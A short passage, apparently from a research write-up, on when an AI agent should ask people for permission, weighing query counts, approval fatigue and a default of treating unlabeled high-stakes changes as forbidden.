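Asking about everything does nearly as well as the best scheme, but it takes 100 questions instead of 20. In Anthropic's study, people became less likely to reject dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so asking about everything would probably fall further behind the best scheme in practice.

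As with sensitive acts, the agent needs a default for changes that nobody has labeled. With the same numbers, permitting a low-stakes change gains 1.4 points on average, and permitting a high-stakes one loses 8.2. If the agent can't ask, it should treat an unlabeled change as forbidden when the chance that the stakes are high is more than about 15 percent.

The labels must also account for a change's consequences. Opening a door is a high-stakes change if the wind can then reach a vase, even though the opening itself looks low-stakes.
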